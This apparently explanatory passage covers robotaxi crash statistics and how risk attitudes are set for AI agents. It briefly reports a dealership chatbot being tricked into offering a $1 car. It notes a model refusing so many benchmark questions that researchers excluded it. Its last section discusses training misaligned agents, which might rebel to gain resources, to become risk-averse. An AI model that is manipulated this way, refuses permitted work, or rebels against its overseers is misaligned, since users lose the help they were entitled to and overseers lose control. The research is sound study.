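| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show less than 1 per 100 million | Miles needed to show less than 1 per 300 million |
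|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300 million | 900 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 474 million | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630 million | 1.9 billion |

A fleet can easily fail this test even if it is within the limit. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of driving the first 300 million miles without a death. At a fifth of the limit, the chance is only 55 percent. A death in that period therefore doesn't show that the fleet is over the limit, and the regulator has to decide whether to let it keep driving without knowing whether it is.

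Software updates make the limit harder to check, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the software. Suppose the fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, installs an update and drives another 10 million without one. If all the old miles still count, the upper bound is just under one death per 100 million miles. If none of them count, it is 30. A regulator could count half of them, which gives 1.9, but she would need some reason beyond the mileage itself to believe that the update left most of the driving unchanged.

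She can learn almost nothing about the cars' safety by riding in them. A writer for Understanding Robots took five robotaxi rides in San Francisco, all basically flawless, and noted that nobody should expect a mistake even in 100 typical rides. If each ride is five miles long, 100 rides without a crash only rule out rates worse than one crash every 167 miles.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it publishes no separate figure for them. It compares more common outcomes with human driving in the same cities:

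| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row works out to three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, even with a count as small as three. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in crashes is about 85 to 99 percent.

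The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, has done its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies had to report nearly every contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so the raw counts can't be compared directly. To adjust for this, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent of the crashes.

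Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95 percent interval: 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent.

If we weight each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo had 67 percent fewer. Without this weighting, the overall figure could mislead if Waymo had driven more in cities where people crash less. By city, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 3 percent higher in Austin, where it had two crashes in about half a million miles.

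None of the driverless cars in the study had a fatal crash. That proves little, because at the human rate on those streets they would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one-in-three chance of none.

### Choosing the human driver to compare with

Both analyses leave out freeways, so neither covers the roads where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. On other roads, they compare the cars with different groups of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland. Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also adjusts for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

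These choices greatly affect the result in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure only to about 1.9. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 64 percent below that, rather than the 90 percent reduction the company reports. City streets are probably more dangerous than the region as a whole, so Waymo's adjustment goes in the right direction. Its cars show fewer injury crashes with or without the adjustment, but the adjustment makes the estimated reduction larger.

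Another difficulty is that nearly half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car, in which nobody could be hurt. This lowers the injury rate without making the driving any safer. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

The company also argues that robotaxis could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total mileage by more than 80 percent. That doesn't follow, because the effect depends on which trips they replace. A robotaxi that replaces a human-driven trip would have to drive about five and a half times as far to cause as many injury crashes, but if it replaces a train journey or carries someone who would have stayed at home, every mile adds some risk.

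The average driver is also an easy benchmark to beat. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog, 2026) makes this point in its headline, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the benchmark doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo has a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. By the IIHS figures, such drivers would match Waymo if they crashed about a third as often as the average driver.

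The two analyses give different results for cyclists, such as the one on the wet road. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than the human one, but the interval runs from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's figure, so a regulator who wants no category of road user to be worse off would have to rely mainly on the company's analysis.

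Waymo paid for that analysis, but it publishes the underlying data, and the methods have passed peer review. IIHS paid for the other, a preprint its researchers have submitted to a journal. The preprint is more independent but still uses Waymo's mileage, and two of its three authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. A third study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

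Insurers are not yet ready to base premiums on these results. NAMIC, an association of American insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### Tesla's smaller and less open record

Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage for the period IIHS studied. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that without this mileage, it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

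Early estimates made Tesla's robotaxis look worse than human drivers, partly because robotaxi reports include trivial contacts. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla's own figure for American drivers of its cars is one minor collision every 229,000. If only 22 percent of the 14 were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's robotaxis had about 3.9 such crashes per million miles, close to the human rate in that study. The true share could be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025. A safety monitor was also on board for many of those miles.

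Tesla has since published a more favourable figure. On 21 October 2026 it reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. If the report is complete, it is some evidence that the cars injure people less often than the average driver in the IIHS study, whose rate was 1.49. But their true rate could still be more than three times Waymo's 0.28 in the same study. The report is almost worthless as evidence about deaths, because the upper bound is 96 per 100 million miles.

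The driving was also easier than that of a full taxi service. In 43 crash reports, the highest speed before impact was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. A good record at these speeds is weak evidence that the vehicle would be safe on faster roads.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to black out every crash description it sent to NHTSA, as Electrek reported when the company released all 17. Tesla has again withheld descriptions, this time of four crashes in which test drivers were supervising its new Cybercab. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA announced an audit because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025).

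Five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, but the company doesn't disclose how often operators take over, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Five crashes would be alarming if operators had taken over 100 times, but not if they had done so 100,000 times.

### Whether the car's own estimates are right

A fleet can be safe on average even though its software misjudges risk. Suppose the software estimates that every manoeuvre has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, but one manoeuvre in ten actually has a 10-in-a-billion chance and the rest have none. The average estimate is right and the fleet may be well within its limit, but the software can't identify which manoeuvres to avoid. If the dangerous ones mostly involve passing cyclists in the rain, cyclists bear risks that the software could have reduced.

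The estimate of severity can be wrong too. In 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The recall report showed that the software had given such poles a low damage score, an error that no average crash rate would have revealed.

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. When the car estimates a 1 percent chance that a cyclist will swerve, cyclists should swerve in about one out of 100 such cases. Engineers can test this by collecting every case in which the car gave roughly that estimate and counting the swerves. They should do this separately for rain, darkness and different road users, because overestimates in one group can hide underestimates in another.

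Testers also have to check the danger estimates for the paths the car chose. Suppose 15 candidate paths are equally dangerous but the estimates vary at random. The car picks the path with the lowest estimate, so it picks the one whose danger it has underestimated most. Its estimates can therefore be right on average across all 15 paths but consistently too low for the paths it drives.

A one-in-a-billion chance of death is too small to confirm by direct testing. For overtaking cyclists on wet roads, the 3/N rule means engineers would need three billion passes without a death. If a car makes one such pass every 1,000 miles, that would take three trillion miles, about as far as all American vehicles drive in a year.

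#### What hard braking and near misses can show

Engineers can partly test the software by counting more frequent events. Suppose it predicts that the car will have to brake hard in one pass out of 1,000. In 100,000 passes they should find about 100 of these, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30. If they find 150, the software underestimates whatever is making the car brake. They can make the same comparison for passes that come within half a metre of the cyclist, and for light contacts once the fleet is large enough.

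Estimating deaths from near misses requires a ratio between the two, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for a machine. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have had about 60. An engineer who applied the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, but there were three. The same ratio would underestimate serious crashes for a machine that makes mistakes rarely but at full speed.

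The most dangerous failures may also leave no warning in these counts. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake for her, so if it narrowly misses her, the trip looks uneventful in its log. Engineers have to find such cases in other ways, such as by running separate detection software on the recordings. And if managers reward engineers for reducing hard stops, the engineers can do it by making the car brake less readily, which would make it less safe.

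Simulation can help with events too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but it can't show whether the software might do dangerous things that people rarely would.

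### The safety case

No single test can confirm that a vehicle keeps within the limit, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, as the new UN rules require. A safety case is an argument that divides the overall claim into parts and links each part to its evidence. Waymo says it relies on a safety case, not its crash comparisons, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. The crash record is then a check on that reasoning.

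For the cyclist, the claim might be that overtaking her in the rain carries no more than the 1.1-in-a-billion chance of death that the risk budget allows. Suppose that a tenth of the cases in which the car fails to detect her, and a tenth of the contacts that come from misjudging her path, would kill her. The engineers could then allow one missed detection in 100 million passes and one such contact in a billion, which together use up the budget. A simplified case, with invented thresholds, would look like this:

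| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses the cyclist in at most 1 in 100 million passes | Two sensing systems that each miss 1 in 10,000 | Both miss the same cyclist within the first million passes |
| A misjudged path leads to contact in at most 1 in a billion passes | Predicted and actual gaps in 100,000 passes, with a margin of six standard deviations | The cyclist is three standard deviations closer than predicted in more than 170 of those passes, when a bell curve gives 135 |
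| The tests still apply | Records of software versions, roads and weather | An update changes detection or prediction, or the car drives in conditions outside the tests |

The first row shows why the argument needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Engineers can test each sensing system, since 30,000 passes without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. But the combined rate is the product of the two, 1 in 100 million, only if the systems fail independently. If road spray blinds both, so that the second misses 1 in 100 of the cyclists the first has missed, the combined rate is 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too high.

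To check independence, the engineers would need about 30,000 cases in which the first system missed a cyclist and the second did not. At one miss per 10,000 passes, collecting them would take 300 million passes, which is no easier than testing the combined rate itself. In practice, they argue from the design, for example that radar and cameras are likely to fail independently because spray affects them differently. A reviewer can reasonably ask for tests in heavy spray before accepting this argument.

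The last column matters most after release. A company with thousands of cars already on the road loses money if it withdraws a claim, so it has a motive to explain away bad results. It should therefore set the thresholds beforehand and tell the regulator what they are. Withdrawing one part of a claim needn't stop the whole fleet. If the cars predict cyclists' movements less accurately than claimed, the operator can have them stay behind cyclists in the rain until engineers find the cause.

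## Delegating risky choices to software agents

An AI agent can follow its instructions and still make an expensive mistake. Ellis and Huang (2026) explain how in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using a case like this one. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. She would have ruled out the layover if she had thought to mention it.

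A software agent is a program built on a language model that can act for its user, such as by buying things, investing money or changing files. Most of the harm it can do falls on the person who chose to use it. This makes the moral proxy problem easier than it is for self-driving cars, because the user has a strong claim to decide how much of her own money to risk. But she can't watch every step, so she and the developer have to decide in advance what the agent may do, how much it may lose, and when it must ask her first.

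### Permissions and spending caps

The mission scope for a software agent that books travel might let it read the user's calendar, search for flights and pay airlines, but not sell shares or delete emails. Within that scope, a spending cap is the simplest risk limit. As with the car that replans, someone has to keep a running total, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $3,000 in 30 purchases.

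A cap on spending also doesn't cap losses. An agent that deletes the only copy of a thesis spends nothing, and one that trades with borrowed money can lose more than its user put in. The rules therefore need to take into account whether the user can undo an action. A reasonable set might be:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days | Yes, if she notices in time | Act, then report |
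| Buy a refundable ticket for up to $600 | Yes, until the refund deadline | Act, then report |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | No | Ask above $50 |
| Sell shares | Only by buying back at the new price | Ask above $200 |
| Delete a backup | No | Always ask |

Suppose an agent tidies 10,000 files and wrongly bins ten of them. If binned files are deleted after 30 days and the user notices only eight of the mistakes by then, she loses two files. Keeping binned files for a year might save both, and would probably cost less than halving the agent's error rate.

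Limits that exist only in an agent's instructions work only if the agent follows them. Limits the agent can't change are safer, such as a $600 limit on its payment card or read-only access to a folder.

### Buying a non-refundable ticket

In this invented example, a trip is worth $1,000 to the traveller, not counting the ticket price. A non-refundable ticket costs $400, and a refundable one costs $520, which she gets back in full if she cancels. The agent estimates a 20 percent chance that she will cancel. The last column uses Buchak's formula with the cautious risk function $r(p) = p^2$, as in the earlier rescue example.

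| Ticket | She travels (80%) | She cancels (20%) | Average | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | +$600 | −$400 | $400 | 240 |
| Refundable | +$480 | $0 | $384 | 307 |

A risk-neutral agent buys the non-refundable ticket and the cautious agent buys the refundable one. If $c$ is the chance of cancelling, the non-refundable ticket is better when:

$$r(1-c) > \frac{400}{520} \approx 0.77$$

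The risk-neutral agent therefore switches to the refundable ticket when the chance of cancelling exceeds 23 percent, and the cautious agent does so above 12 percent. Between those two figures, the choice of ticket depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

The agent could also ask the traveller whether the dates are firm. Suppose its 20 percent estimate of the chance of cancellation averages over four in five travellers who have firm dates and cancel 5 percent of the time, and one in five who have tentative dates and cancel 80 percent of the time. On average, the non-refundable ticket is better by $94 for travellers with firm dates, while the refundable ticket is better by $296 for those with tentative dates. Without asking, a risk-neutral agent would buy the non-refundable ticket for everyone, losing an average of $296 for one traveller in five. Asking avoids that loss, so the answer is worth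 about $59 per traveller on average.

As with the car behind the van, the agent should ask the traveller when her answer is worth more than the wait. If the interruption costs her $2 worth of attention and fares rise by an average of $3 an hour, her answer is worth waiting about 19 hours for. But the agent may not need to wait, because it can buy the refundable ticket now, ask afterwards, and swap it for the cheaper one if her dates are firm and the fare is still available.

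For a $12 cinema ticket with the same proportions, the answer would be worth about $1.80. That is too little to justify interrupting the user, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking. If the agent asked about every such purchase, its user might also start approving requests without reading them, and her approval of a $4,000 purchase would then offer little protection.

This rule helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. The agent that booked the long layover may have detected none about what "cheapest" meant. The agent should therefore show the user the main details, such as total travel time and refund terms, before any large purchase she can't undo, even if it has no questions for her.

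### Matching the agent's caution to the user's

Someone still has to decide how cautious the agent should be when it doesn't ask. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models for this. The research organisation Rethink Priorities produced the report with funding from OpenAI.

A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant would. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user picks a tool much as she would pick a pension fund. The proxy model suits an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its decisions as hers.

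The case for a proxy is weaker in investing, where someone who always makes the safe choice can end up much poorer. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's hypothetical figures for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about $390,000 and lost at most 14 percent along the way, while an aggressive one grew to about $892,000 and lost at most 44 percent. An agent that copied its user's nervousness about each investment might not serve her goal of a comfortable retirement. But if she needs the money next year, she can't wait for the aggressive portfolio to recover, so the agent needs information about her plans as well as her attitude to risk.

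The report lists seven ways to divide control between user and developer, starting with the most control for the user:

1. The agent copies the user's attitude completely.
2. It copies her attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default and adjusts partly towards her.
4. It uses the attitude common among people like her.
5. She chooses from a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
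6. The developer sets the attitude but varies it with the subject or the stakes.
7. The developer sets one attitude for everything.

For travel, the menu might include a very cautious booking agent, a less cautious one and a risk-neutral one. Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to test each agent and publish results such as the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the prices paid. A developer can't easily do this for a proxy agent, since each user's copy behaves differently.

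After a bad result, an agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask, "Do you still want us to make decisions like these?" Her answer would be better evidence of her attitude to risk than her rating of the outcome, because a risk worth taking can still turn out badly.

#### Outer limits and defaults

The second arrangement needs someone to decide which attitudes to risk are unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an investment agent so risk-seeking that it might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. A developer who knowingly released such an agent could be reckless, and one who had never tested for the problem could be negligent. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer no general threshold for what is unreasonable, because it depends on the stakes and the kind of task.

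As with risk settings in cars, only limits that protect the user from herself can be criticized as paternalistic. A developer might therefore let an agent gamble a user's own savings after a clear warning, but not a client's money, even if she tells it to.

A developer who knows nothing about a user also has to pick a default attitude to risk. In one set of experiments that the report cites, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk-averse and 13 to 29 percent were risk-neutral, so a risk-neutral default would fit a minority. Buchak's rule favours a cautious default, but Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an overcautious financial planner costs a client future income.

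In the flight example, with a 15 percent chance of cancelling, the refundable ticket costs $42 more on average. That is modest for one trip but adds up to $4,200 over 100 trips. A cautious default therefore makes more sense for rare, large purchases than for an office's daily flight bookings.

The developer should also say who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy. A Chevrolet dealership did not have to honour its chatbot's offer of a car for $1, which a user had tricked it into making. Both chatbots worked for the seller, so these cases don't settle who pays when a buyer's agent makes a mistake. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses a hypothetical mistake that several parties could have prevented. The developer, for example, could have made the model more reliable.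 Without an agreement in advance, each party could blame the others.

### Describing a preference or showing it

A proxy agent can learn its user's attitude to risk from what the user says or does. Ellis and Huang compared these two sources in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, and in others the two were close. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices while writing.

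Finally, the subjects made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received only the subject's past choices, and the other received only the subject's written instructions. The agents' choices could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write good instructions.

The agent given past choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones, and the agent given instructions predicted 71 percent. The gap is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question in 13. With only two past choices, an agent predicted as well as it did with the instructions. For someone deciding whether to let an agent spend their money, it matters more that both agents chose differently from the subject more than a quarter of the time. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, since people don't always make the same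 choice twice.

The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people find them hard to write. When an AI wrote them, an agent using them did about as well as the one with the past choices. Past choices worked better for about half the subjects and instructions for about a quarter, with no difference for the rest.

When subjects had to give an agent either their choices or their instructions, the share who picked the one that worked better for them was not significantly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on users to pick the method. The developer could hold back a few of each user's past decisions, see which method predicts them better, and use that one.

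Clatterbuck and colleagues consider people's track records and descriptions of their own general attitude to risk more reliable than their choices between lotteries. They also suggest that sorting users into a few preset risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude.

The two findings are compatible, because Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict other lottery choices. Their result doesn't show that an agent could infer from two lottery choices which plane ticket to buy. A record of the user's bookings would probably be better evidence, but it can also be misleading. For example, she may have bought refundable tickets only because her employer was paying.

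### How cautious language models are

If nobody tells an agent how cautious to be, its behaviour depends on the language model it runs on. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, Rethink Priorities preprint, November 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four Chinese developers.

The researchers measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it treats as equal to a gamble. In the basic version, the model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens, and they repeated each choice 50 times. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion. Because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens, a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount at 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

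The researchers also tested 15 older and newer OpenAI models. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The pattern was less regular among smaller models, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of risk-neutral. Older models from several companies could usually work out the average too, but other details of the situation were more likely to outweigh it in their choices.

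Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models because it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, the model managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a sure return of about 5.5 percent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. In a version with a sure 6 percent, Opus 5 wrote that although the gamble had the higher average return, the fund owed its pensions regardless of its returns, and retired teachers could hardly recover from a shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in the pension scenario, but they mostly treated the other scenarios as arithmetic.

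The preprint describes Opus 5's answers as "substantially more stable" than the other models', but its table shows they were the least stable of the four models compared. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and no more than 0.034 for the other three. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately also moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens and didn't move the others' at all.

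Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. For example, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76, and Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed the same. The leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of a $10 gamble's average value for certainty, but about 15 percent with $10 million at stake. An agent that a user tries with $1,000 may therefore invest differently when she gives it her life savings.

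Too much caution can make an agent useless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused one question 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure amount came first, which suggests that the refusals depended more on wording than on risk.

#### What lottery answers can't show

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does in real tasks. Most of the bets were hypothetical, and all had even odds and stated payoffs. When an agent books a flight, nobody tells it the chance of cancellation, and it may not notice that the dates are tentative. The researchers also cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behavior as agents. A developer would learn more by simulating thousands of bookings and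 measuring how many tickets were wasted and how much money was spent on refundable ones.

Instructions can also considerably change a model's attitude to risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) described a cautious, neutral or risk-taking character to agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3. In a repeated game, the agents could earn more by going further for food but were then more likely to meet a predator. Predators caught the cautious agents in 14.5 percent of trials, the neutral ones in 26.6 percent and the risk-takers in 58.1 percent. A developer could use such descriptions to let users choose an agent's attitude to risk, but a careless phrase in an agent's instructions might also make it reckless.

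### Training an agent to be cautious

Developers can also build an attitude to risk into the model itself. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried this to guard against misaligned agents rather than to match users' attitudes to risk. A misaligned agent, meaning one with goals that people don't want it to have, might rebel for a small chance of gaining enormous resources. If it were risk-averse about its own resources, it would prefer a modest, reliable payment, so people could more easily pay it to cooperate.

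The target was a particular degree of caution, known as constant absolute risk aversion. For a gamble $X$ in dollars, the certainty equivalent is:

$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right], \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

If a risk-averse person values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, their agent should choose a sure $40 over that gamble. It should still prefer a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

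The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 statements in the first person, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the formula. They made 12 versions.
2. They put it in the instructions of a copy of the model, which acted as the teacher.
3. A second copy, the student, responded without the constitution to open-ended situations from fields such as personal finance and charity.
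4. Training adjusted the student so that its wording became more like what the teacher would have written.

The researchers left choices between two options with numerical probabilities out of the training situations and kept them for testing. They used two sizes each of two open models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, they also trained models directly on low-stakes examples from the test.

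On average, the Gemma students became nearly as cautious as their teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less. The constitution worked better when it described what the agent was like than when it gave procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Gemma's caution carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, but more weakly to saving lives and to another user's money.

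The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or making the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen students made the intended choice in 90 and 95 percent of these cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the test's usual format. With Gemma, the models trained on the usual format did as well as the students or better. The Qwen figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat, because they come from the best of 12 students.

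Training also had unwanted effects. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models came to favour immediate rewards more strongly, which could be a problem in an agent that invests for someone's retirement. Their general ability hardly changed.

This attitude would serve the traveller poorly if the agent applied it to her money. Under the formula, with a trip worth $1,000, the agent would pay $120 extra for the refundable ticket whenever the chance of cancelling was above about 1 in 9,300. The cautious agent in the earlier example paid extra only when the chance was above 12 percent. The weaker transfer to another user's money may therefore be an advantage, since a developer could want an agent to be very cautious about gaining resources for itself but to follow its user's attitude to risk when spending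 her money.
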